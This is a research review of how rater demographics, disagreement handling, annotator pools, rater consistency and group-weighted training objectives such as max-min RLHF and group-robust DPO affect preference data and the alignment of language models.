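In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on different groups' ratings to test how a model would behave after learning from one group, which ranking finished models does not show. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the US and half in Germany. Each person judged five responses to questions about gender, rating them from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias. The responses came from a model without safety filters, so some were very offensive.

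In Ali and colleagues' study, men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a response a higher toxicity rating. If a woman had a 50% chance of giving the higher rating, a comparable man would have a chance of about 45%. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five scales, and the researchers did not train separate models by country.

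The researchers used DPO to train models on ratings from three pairs of groups. The table also gives the agreement within each group on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Models compared | Agreement within each group | Behaviour measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | 0.39 and 0.33 | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
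| White minus Black | 0.35 and 0.44 | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | 0.38 and 0.38 | Toxicity | −0.035 |

The differences are averages across seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and all three are statistically significant. Emotional awareness was scored yes or no, so a difference of 0.049 means that about five more responses in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. Toxicity was scored from 0 to 1. Training on one group's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and training on one group's emotional awareness ratings had no significant effect on toxicity.

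Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings were less emotionally aware. This may be because generous raters approve of responses that stricter raters reject, so a model can satisfy them without changing as much. A group's average rating can therefore be a poor guide to how training on its ratings will change a model.

Ali and colleagues used the same number of ratings from both groups in each pair, so dataset size does not explain the differences. But the datasets were small. Only 138 participants were Black, and each rated five responses, so the White and Black datasets had at most 690 ratings each for emotional awareness. The two groups also judged partly different responses, because each person saw only five from a shared collection of 1,761.

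Repeating the experiment on seven language models does not remove this source of chance, because all seven learned from the same ratings. A useful control would divide the participants at random, train a model on each half and measure how much the two differ. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) notes a similar problem in its own study of group-specific training, where other properties of a group's data, such as how much its members disagree, could produce the same patterns as demographic labels. It mentions "pseudo-groups" made by dividing respondents at random. The study also had to drop or merge small groups, so its results exclude respondents who fitted none of its 13 groups. Changing how respondents are grouped can therefore also change who is counted.

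The scores in Ali and colleagues' experiment came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with two human experts about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses. Though reasonably accurate, its scores could still be biased towards one group's idea of emotional awareness. Occhipinti and colleagues found that language models' ratings tend to be closest to those of White and college-educated people. If this is true of GPT-4o-mini, its scores would give an advantage to the model trained on White participants' ratings.

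The three comparisons show the effects of who the raters were, because each model learned from different people. Agreement within groups was modest, so a "conservative" or "female" model reflects an average of people who often disagreed.

Training a model on a group's judgements doesn't always help it predict that group's judgements. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 American crowdworkers pairs of similar comments that mentioned different groups, such as Muslims and Lutherans, and asked whether a moderator could fairly delete one comment but not the other. The workers gave their own opinion and guessed what the average American would say.

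Their own opinions varied with age, politics and education. For example, the odds of accepting different treatment for the two comments were 21% lower among people whose education ended with high school than among university graduates. Lerner and colleagues then added data from an earlier study and trained a small language model, BERT, on each group's answers. The scores below are balanced accuracy, where random guessing gives 50%.

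| Model trained on | Predicting non-White raters | Predicting White raters |
|---|---|---|
| Non-White raters | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| White raters | 58.4% | 66.5% |
| All raters | 57.4% | 64.5% |

The model trained on non-White raters predicted White raters slightly better than it predicted non-White raters. A model trained on people under 38 predicted people aged 38 and over better than a model trained on that older group did. The groups supplied different amounts of data and may have differed in how consistent they were, and either difference could have contributed to these results.

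The choice of labels is another likely reason. Most of the earlier data contained only guesses about the average American, so Lerner and colleagues trained their models on those guesses instead of personal opinions, and every group was trying to estimate the same thing. The models still differed significantly by gender, race and age when tested on everyone's answers, which is a composition effect, but the experiment does not show what would happen if each group had given its own views.

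### Keeping, averaging or outvoting disagreement

In Ali and colleagues' study, the method for handling disagreement between raters had a larger effect than the choice of group. Each response had an average of 3.1 raters, who disagreed about 85% of the time. Ali and colleagues trained models on five versions of the toxicity data and compared each trained model with the same model before training. The numbers of ratings below follow from their description of the data.

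| Treatment of disagreement | Ratings available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each response | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than majority voting did, over twice the 0.035 difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. The rating scale also had a larger effect than gender. When Ali and colleagues merged the five-point ratings into two categories, toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242, a difference of 0.044.

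Unlike the comparison between demographic groups, this experiment did not clearly control for the amount of data. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many ratings as a majority vote, and requiring unanimity leaves very few. The result for averaging is the most informative because averaging leaves one rating per response, as majority voting does, but worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The gap of 0.071 between averaging and majority voting therefore probably comes from how the methods combine ratings, not from how many they keep.

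Majority voting is also a poor fit for this dataset. Each response has about three raters choosing among five possible ratings, so often no rating has a majority or even a clear lead. The researchers broke ties at random, which made the "majority" one person's rating in those cases. That may explain why majority voting performed so much like using one person's rating for every response. The result might be less extreme with ten raters for each response or a simple choice between two responses.

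All five models drew on ratings from the same participants, so the difference between averaging and majority voting is not a composition effect like those in demographic comparisons. It isn't strictly a partition effect either, because the rule for combining ratings changed. The difference between keeping every rating and taking majorities is somewhat closer to a scale effect, since each majority-vote panel acts as a small group, but the panels are specific to individual responses and don't divide the raters into lasting groups.

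Lerner and colleagues made a similar comparison with demographic groups. Their pooled model gave every annotation the same weight, so groups that supplied more data had more influence. They compared it with an ensemble of nine models that decides by majority vote. Each model was trained on annotations from one group: two gender groups, two racial groups, two age groups and three political groups.

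The comparison of both methods covered 24 combinations of the four characteristics, such as White Democratic women aged 38 and over. The committee was significantly more accurate for nine combinations, and the pooled model was not significantly better for any. The committee also did better for most of the broader groups. Its accuracy was 60.5% for non-White raters and 68.4% for White raters, compared with 56.5% and 63.0% for the pooled model.

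Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to showing a partition effect, because both methods use the same annotations. But each person belongs to four groups, so the division is not a partition, and the comparison also changes the rule from counting annotations to counting groups. Politics has three of the nine votes because Lerner and colleagues divided it into three categories. If they had also divided age into three, age would have had more influence.

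A committee of models is also often more accurate than a single model, even when its members aren't based on demographic groups, so nine models trained on random subsets of the annotations would have been a fairer comparison than one model trained on all of them. White Democratic women aged 38 and over, one of the largest groups, gained 3.4 points, so the benefit can't come only from giving small groups more weight.

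The evidence for particular small groups is weak. The largest gain, from 44.7% to 54.8%, was for a combination with only five people. The reported uncertainty comes from 20 different splits of the same data into training and test sets, so it does not show how much the results would change with different people.

### Differences that the responses hide

Raters can express only the preferences that the available responses allow. If a grieving user would prefer a religious reply but all four options are secular, their choice won't reveal that preference. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens and collected a dataset called Community Alignment to reduce the problem.

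Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses to everyday requests, written to express different values, such as traditional rather than secular ones, or personal autonomy rather than economic and physical security. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests in English, and nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy. By the researchers' measure, these answers matched the values of only 41% of participants.

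Developers usually create response options by sampling several times from one or more models. With four samples from a single model, the options included a traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and a response emphasising security 30% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model to write four responses at once, representing diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

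The measured difference between groups can change greatly with how often the response sets include an option the groups disagree about. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another would choose a traditional response whenever one is available. If 15% of the sets include such a response, the groups choose it in 12% and 3% of all sets, a gap of 9 percentage points. If 60% of the sets include one, they choose it in 48% and 12%, a gap of 36 points. The groups' preferences are the same in both cases, but detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence would take about six times as many ratings.

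Zhang and colleagues tested whether this affects training. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of response options: the original responses from 21 models, new ones sampled repeatedly from one Llama model, and varied ones that the same Llama model wrote together. A language model judge then chose the options closest to a particular value, such as tradition. The researchers fine-tuned models on these choices and measured how often the judge rated a model's responses as expressing the value better after fine-tuning than before.

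The fine-tuned models won about half the time, no better than chance, with either set of independently sampled responses, including the set from 21 models. They won around 70% to 90% of the time with the varied responses, which came from a single model prompted for variety.

Only the response options changed in this experiment, while the judge's values stayed the same, so it shows neither a composition effect nor a partition effect among raters. Using the same judge for training and testing may also have made the win rates a less reliable guide to what people would prefer, but it doesn't explain why varied options worked so much better.

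If a study finds that two countries prefer similar responses, their people may agree, or the options may have been too similar to reveal a disagreement. More varied options can reveal a disagreement that seldom matters in practice, because an ordinary model would rarely produce one of the responses in question. To learn how much grouping affects a finished model, a developer would need options similar to the responses that the model might learn to give.

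### Redrawing the groups while keeping the raters

A direct test of how grouping raters affects language models would involve training models on the same ratings grouped in many different ways. Such a test is hard to find, and there may not be one yet. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026), which is about steering learned judgements with honest feedback, may be an exception.

Some existing datasets would suit this test better than others. In HUMAINE and PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so different people seldom judged the same responses. Researchers would have to compare groups using fitted scores, which could mix differences in preferences with differences in topics. Ali and colleagues' data have only about three raters for each response, too few to divide into groups.

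Community Alignment is more promising. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries, and at least ten people judged the same options for 2,582 of the prompts. Researchers could give each age band one vote, then do the same with gender or ethnic groups, and count how many prompts get a different winning response. Random groups of the same sizes would show how many changes to expect by chance. That number could be high because, with only ten raters for a prompt, three age bands would have three or four raters each, and one person could decide a group's vote.

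A smaller version of the test could use Lerner and colleagues' three political models. They would vote on each pair of comments, and three new models, trained on the same annotators divided into three age bands, would vote on the same pairs. The annotators, the number of groups and the voting rule would stay the same, so any difference in the outcomes beyond the usual variation between training runs would be a zoning effect.

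## What changes from one annotator pool to another

Annotator pools differ in how their ratings are collected, as well as in the raters' countries and ages. Visitors to a voting site write their own prompts and vote when they feel like it, contractors follow instructions for pay, and experts judge answers in their own field. The resulting datasets often favour different behaviour, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the raters themselves.

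### What seven datasets reward

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding what a preference dataset rewards without having to guess in advance. The method converts both responses in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns 32 features for each dataset and rebuilds each difference from a few of them, typically about four.

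These features have no names at first. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the two responses, for example that one uses emojis. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate with the feature's values. They then relate each feature to the raters' choices:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

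Here $z_j$ is how much more strongly A shows feature $j$ than B does, and $\ell$ is the difference in length, which the formula includes because raters often favour longer answers. The table shows how much A's win rate changes from pairs where B shows the feature more to pairs where A does. Since the order of the responses is random, a change of −31 points means that the response with the feature wins about 34.5% of the time, not 19%.

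| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate role play | −14 | 9% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
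| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Reddit | Makes a joke instead of giving advice | +3 | 11% |

Each dataset has its own features, so the rows are not strictly comparable. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model look for the same features in 10,000 examples from each. An informal tone helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF and PRISM. In PRISM, no other feature in the comparison had a larger effect. Some preferences were more widely shared, such as those for direct answers and structured formatting.

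The features describe some datasets much better than others. They achieve 93% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so they miss most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF. The effects are correlations, so raters may have responded to something else that tends to occur with a feature.

Conflicts like these matter when a developer combines datasets, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Nano. Suppose a refusal wins 34.5% of the relevant pairs from LMArena and 57% of those from HH-RLHF, which is roughly what the table implies. The pooled vote then favours refusing only if LMArena supplies less than about 31% of these pairs. (A reward model can partly tell the sources apart from the wording of the prompts, so the real changeover would be less sharp.)

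### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues also tested the effect of reversing some LMArena votes. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They then trained small reward models, based on Llama 3.2 3B, separately on the original and altered votes, and tested them on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

The corrected model answered 46.2% of the safety questions correctly, up from 8.9% for the original. Guessing would give 25%, so the original model had evidently learned to prefer unsafe answers. Scores on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by less than the margin of error.

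The same change affected the ranking of finished models. With 1,000 votes reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A gain of that size raises a model's chance of beating an equally rated opponent from 50% to 66%.

The experiment works as if different people had judged those 1,000 pairs, so it comes closest to a composition effect. It shows how much a small set of votes can matter to a reward model. It doesn't show what another pool would have chosen, because the researchers chose the new answers themselves.

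### Separating the raters from what they rated

It would be easy to conclude that LMArena visitors care less about safety than HH-RLHF raters do. The data don't establish this, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions. Movva and colleagues write the process that produces a preference record as a product of three probabilities:

$$P(x)\;\times\;P(y_A,y_B\mid x)\;\times\;P(\text{choice}\mid x,y_A,y_B)$$

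Only the last factor involves the raters' judgement, and even that depends on what the developer asked them to judge.

Two pools with identical views can prefer refusals at different rates if their datasets contain different mixes of requests. Suppose that in both pools, 80% of people want a refusal when a request is dangerous and 10% want one when it is harmless. If 80% of the refusals in one pool's dataset are responses to harmless requests, its raters prefer the refusal in 24% of comparisons. If 80% of the refusals in the other pool's dataset are responses to dangerous requests, its raters prefer the refusal in 66%.

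Harmless requests can't fully explain why LMArena visitors vote against refusals. Where the refusal feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found that one response had correctly refused a toxic request, while the other often complied. LMArena visitors judge the answers to their own requests, and someone who asks for toxic material probably wants it. By contrast, Anthropic asked raters to judge harmlessness in part of HH-RLHF, so their votes against compliance may partly reflect those instructions.

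Developers also select and instruct raters differently. Coyne notes that Anthropic chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues and did not filter them by agreement, whereas OpenAI did. DeepMind asked raters whether responses broke particular rules, such as one against offering financial advice.

The Reddit data differ even more. People wrote the comments, and their preferences are inferred from upvotes. Movva and colleagues counted one comment as preferred over another if it had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. It may be that no one compared the two side by side.

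Community Alignment shows that a feature's effect on win rate can be misleading without context. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. In the examples the researchers read, sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request, so the raters may have disliked off-topic answers.

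To isolate the effect of the pool, researchers would have to give both pools the same pairs under the same instructions. The table below treats refusing on LMArena and not complying in HH-RLHF as the same behaviour, and the published data fill only two of its four cells.

| Share choosing the refusal | Pairs from LMArena | Pairs from HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena visitors | about 35% | unknown |
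| HH-RLHF raters | unknown | about 57% |

If HH-RLHF raters chose the refusal in 42% of the LMArena pairs and LMArena visitors chose it in 50% of the HH-RLHF pairs, the difference between the pools would account for 7 of the 22 percentage points separating the datasets, and the difference between the pairs would account for the other 15. If these two missing figures were instead 57% and 35%, the pools would account for the whole difference.

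Detecting a 7-point gap reliably would take nearly 800 independent judgements from each pool, and more if each rater supplied many of them. Researchers could measure the effect of the instructions by repeating the experiment with each dataset's original ones. Comparing random halves of each pool would show how much difference to expect by chance. Even this design would not show why the pools differ, because voting-site visitors and contractors differ in age, motivation and pay all at once.

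Some preferences differ among people recruited for the same dataset. In Community Alignment, most raters preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs, and this preference varied with age and education. Raters in different countries also responded differently to recommendations of traditional, cautious choices. Because everyone's preferences were collected the same way, these results are better evidence of differences between people than a comparison of Reddit with PRISM, though some of the differences could still come from the prompts, many of which raters wrote themselves.

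Raters within one pool also disagree when they judge the same two responses to the same prompt. *Diverging Preferences* reports that in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, raters had strong preferences in opposite directions for 11% of pairs. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements that the researchers examined.

### Disagreement among experts

Specialist raters do not necessarily share a single standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated the same 360 responses to invented mental health requests, using a shared rubric with eight criteria. Four language models wrote the responses.

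The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the criteria, below the 0.40 that researchers typically treat as a minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In interviews, one psychiatrist emphasised safety, another emphasised keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context.

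A low intraclass correlation can also arise when the responses are all of similar quality, because raters then have little variation to agree about. That can't fully explain the low correlation here, since some raters' average scores differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A model trained on only one of these psychiatrists' ratings could have quite a different target from a model trained on another's.

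Jafari and colleagues argue that a larger pool would not resolve such disagreement. It would give a more stable average than three people can, but an average of incompatible clinical approaches isn't necessarily a good target. The study included no crowdworkers, so it can't show whether experts agree more than other people do, or whether they favour different responses.

### Filtering raters by consistency

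Developers also change a pool after recruiting it, by removing raters who seem unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines how often people contradict themselves and what happens when the least consistent are removed.

PRISM looked for cases where one person had scored nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 cases (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which is hard to explain as a preference.

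They also used PluriHarms, in which people score how harmful prompts are. The rate there was 36%, but four of the seven pairs of prompts asked for meaningfully different things, so some differences in score were reasonable. For the other three pairs, which made the same request in different words, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of responses again after three days. They favoured the same response in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then used only the "much better" choices to test models. Slight preferences look like weak evidence, though ten people are too few for precise figures.

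To compare raters in PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater $a$ and theme $t$:

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t}=\frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance in random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means a rater's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Raters with higher ratios tended to give lower harm ratings on average (correlation −0.65). The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half.

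However, the ratio may not measure consistency very well. Two prompts about self-harm can differ greatly in danger, because one person may want to avoid risks and another may want instructions. A rater who scores them 20 and 90 will look less consistent than one who scores both 90, but may be judging more carefully. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect whether raters treat a whole subject as dangerous or distinguish between requests.

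Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters reverses the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. In their appendix, they report 17 reversals when they keep only the more consistent half of the raters and 11 when they keep only the less consistent half, but they don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Removing a random half would probably reverse some labels too.

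The average ratings of the two halves differ by more than 13 points. The paper's summary also gives that figure as the shift caused by filtering, but if the halves are equally large, dropping one moves the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

A developer who filters raters is still choosing a pool, so any resulting change in the training target is a composition effect, even if the developer thinks of the filtering as quality control. With this dataset, keeping only the "consistent" raters would give the developer a stricter standard of harm.

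Checking the raters' demographics would probably not reveal the change, because the filtered pool could match the census and still be stricter than the unfiltered one. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the inconsistency ratio from race, gender, age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures, and none had a clear effect. For example, the estimated difference for women was 0.044, with a standard error of 0.024, on a ratio that averaged somewhat below 1.

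After accounting for those traits, about 51% of the remaining variation in inconsistency was between themes and about 11% was between raters, as one would expect if some themes contain more varied prompts than others. Rewriting or separating unclear items may therefore improve the data more than removing raters.

### Working conditions

Raters' circumstances could also affect their choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that people under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper describes a way to test this but has no results yet.

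A large workforce might not remove the effect of strain on the ratings. If strain affects a fraction $f$ of the ratings and raises the chance of choosing a comforting response by $\delta$, the share of all ratings that favor the comforting response rises by $f\delta$. With $f=0.2$ and $\delta=0.15$, a share of 50% becomes 53%, however many ratings the developer collects. With the weak penalty used in earlier examples ($\beta=0.1$), the trained model would then give the comforting response 77% of the time.

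Shared conditions also make a pool less informative than its size suggests. If $N$ raters work in groups of $n$, and $\rho$ measures how alike the ratings within a group are, the number of independent raters they are worth is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a within-group correlation of $\rho=0.1$, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 give an estimate only about as precise as one from 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the estimate less certain but does not itself shift the average. Nobody has measured $\rho$ among preference raters, so these figures are illustrative.

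The evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent or abusive material. The same contractors may also employ preference raters, but public records do not show how often people move between the tasks. Comparing raters' judgments of the same prompts before and after difficult assignments would help show whether strain affects those judgments.

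Pay varies between annotator pools. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered its specialist raters $250 an hour, while Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, paid people in an online experiment about $15. The tasks and qualifications also differed so much that we can't tell from these two projects how pay affects preferences. A developer could find out by randomly assigning different pay rates or time limits to raters from one pool.

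### Whether raters' vocabulary reaches the model

A popular theory holds that language models have picked up their annotators' English. In the journalist Alex Hern's version, summarised by Willison (2024), medical papers had begun to use "delve" far more often, the word is more common in formal Nigerian English, and companies such as OpenAI often outsource annotation to countries like Nigeria.

The available information about OpenAI's raters fits this account only loosely. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeats figures that put the share of Filipino or Bangladeshi raters at half, but these may not cover every model or contractor.

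To test part of the theory, Juzek and Ward had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, one from before post-training and one from after, continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. Use of the word "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 times per million words after post-training. Post-training included more than preference learning, so this comparison alone can't show that preference learning caused the increase.

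One study tested whether raters like the words that had become common after post-training. It used 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, in which one version contained many more of these words. The study recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, and excluded 47% for failing attention checks, answering too fast or leaving too much unfinished. The remaining raters chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

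A preference that small could still matter. With $\beta=0.1$, a model trained on it would choose the wordier style 72% of the time. But the evidence for it is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person supplied about 19. A second analysis allows for differences between people and abstracts, but it tests whether the share differs from zero, when it should test whether it differs from 50%. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors from 50%, a difference that could easily be chance.

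The preference also reversed for "nuanced", one of the most overused words. When the version with more of the listed words contained "nuanced", raters chose it 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. Their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), found signs of a similar reaction to "delve".

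The experiment included no raters from outside Africa and Asia, so it cannot show that the preference comes from African or Asian English. Juzek and Ward offer other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before language models arrived. People skimming an unfamiliar abstract may also take elaborate vocabulary as a sign of quality, wherever they live. Giving the same 30 pairs to Nigerian and American raters of similar ages, with the same instructions and pay, would test the dialect explanation directly.

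## Training objectives that give each group a say

A developer who finds that groups of raters prefer different responses has to decide how much each group should count. Pooling all the ratings gives each group influence in proportion to the number it supplies. Several training objectives give small groups more influence, but all of them require a person or an algorithm to define the groups.

### What pooling can cost a minority

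*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes. The researchers trained a single reward model on both groups' choices and varied the ratio between the groups. The table shows how often the model predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
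| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the loss in accuracy occurs by a ratio of two to one, where the model already predicts the minority's preferences slightly worse than guessing would. The overall accuracy reported in the paper falls from 68.6% to 56.8%, but it weights the two groups equally. If the test raters had the same ten-to-one ratio as the training raters, overall accuracy would be 68.9%, so the developer would see no sign of a problem.

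Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a model trained on a single pooled reward must fall short of a group's ideal model by at least an amount proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and $\eta$ is its share of the population. They call this an impossibility result, but no single model can be ideal for groups that want different things, so a different training objective can only change which groups the model falls short for.

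Pooling raters with conflicting preferences can make a reward model less accurate even when no group outnumbers the others. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. One pooled reward model matched 46.9% of their choices, while separate models for three clusters of raters matched 67.9%. The paper attributes the problem to a dominant majority, although the simulation assigned 20 raters to each preference.

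### Equal weight for each group

The simplest remedy is to average the loss within each of the $K$ groups, then average the groups:

$$\min_r\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{g=1}^{K}L_g(r)$$

Recruiting the same number of people from every group has much the same effect. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in a large values survey, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. They then used language models to turn the answers into about 500,000 synthetic preference pairs.

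India and Zimbabwe have 100 respondents each, although India has more than eighty times as many people. This did not affect the paper's own tests, which used a separate model for each country. If a developer pooled the dataset without further weights, each Zimbabwean would count as much as more than eighty Indians. How the survey divides countries into units would also affect the result. If it had treated four regions of India as separate units, India's share would rise from 5% (1 of 20) to 17% (4 of 23).

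Equal weighting corrects only for size. If two groups of equal size disagree, it gives the same target as pooling.

### The max-min objective

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed training the language model for whichever group it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Each group has its own reward model $r_g$. At every step, the language model writes responses, all the reward models score them, and the developer updates the language model to increase the reward of the group with the lowest average reward. If another group then has the lowest average, the next update favours that group.

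The method can also run without group labels. The developer chooses the number of clusters, assigns each rater to the cluster whose reward model best predicts their choices, refits each model to the raters in its cluster, and repeats. In a test with 60 simulated raters and two clusters, every rater was in the right cluster after four rounds.

In one comparison, GPT-4 judged responses to 50 instructions. The max-min model beat the original model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A model trained on data pooled from the two groups at a ten-to-one ratio beat it 55.1% and 45.1% of the time. Serving the minority did not lower the majority's win rate here, so the two groups' preferences cannot have been exact opposites.

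The fifteen raters who chose between a direct medical answer (D) and a hedged one (H) are a harder case, because every gain for one side is a loss for the other.

| Grouping | Share preferring D in each group | D's worst group | H's worst group | Max-min choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 3/5, 3/5, 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | **H** |
| Age | 5/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 | **D** |

The ratings, the rule and the number of groups are the same, so this is a zoning effect, though an unusual one. Max-min chooses H in 28% of the ways to divide these raters into three groups of five and D in only 1.2%, and the other 71% are ties. The divisions in which it chooses H are exactly those in which D would win if each group had one vote.

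The table assumes that the developer must pick one answer, but a language model can vary its answers. Suppose it gives D with probability $q$. In a group where a share $p$ prefers D, a member gets their preferred answer with an average probability of

$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)$$

At $q=\tfrac12$ this equals one half for every group. A higher $q$ hurts any group that mostly prefers H, and a lower $q$ hurts any group that mostly prefers D. A coin flip therefore gives the highest minimum whenever there is at least one group of each kind. There is in both groupings in the table, and in every other division into three groups of five, because each side has too many supporters to be a minority in all three groups. So the zoning effect disappears if the objective uses vote shares and the model can mix its answers. The number of groups still matters, since treating all fifteen raters as one group gives H every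 time.

### Why splitting groups lowers the minimum

The scale effect of max-min has a known direction. Suppose a developer splits a group of $n$ raters into parts with $n_1$ and $n_2$ members. If the group's average approval of a response was $m$, and the averages in the two parts are $m_1$ and $m_2$, then

$$m=\frac{n_1m_1+n_2m_2}{n}\;\ge\;\min(m_1,m_2)$$

At least one part therefore has an average no higher than the whole group's was. The other groups have not changed, so the lowest average falls or stays the same. This holds for every response and every mix of responses, so the best achievable minimum cannot rise either.

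The proof does not determine which response will win. Max-min selects H if the fifteen raters are treated as a single group or divided by country into three groups, and D if they are divided into three age groups. If they are divided into all nine combinations of country and age, each response has at least one group in which nobody prefers it, so both score zero and tie.

Part of the fall can be due to chance. If 10,000 raters each have a 60% chance of preferring D, whatever their group, the lowest share among ten groups of 1,000 will typically be about 58%. Among a hundred groups of 100, it will be about 48%, and the developer will seem to have found a group that prefers H.

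### Group-robust optimisation

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the same idea to DPO. Their objective minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{g}L_g(\pi)=\min_{\pi}\max_{\alpha}\sum_{g}\alpha_g L_g(\pi)$$

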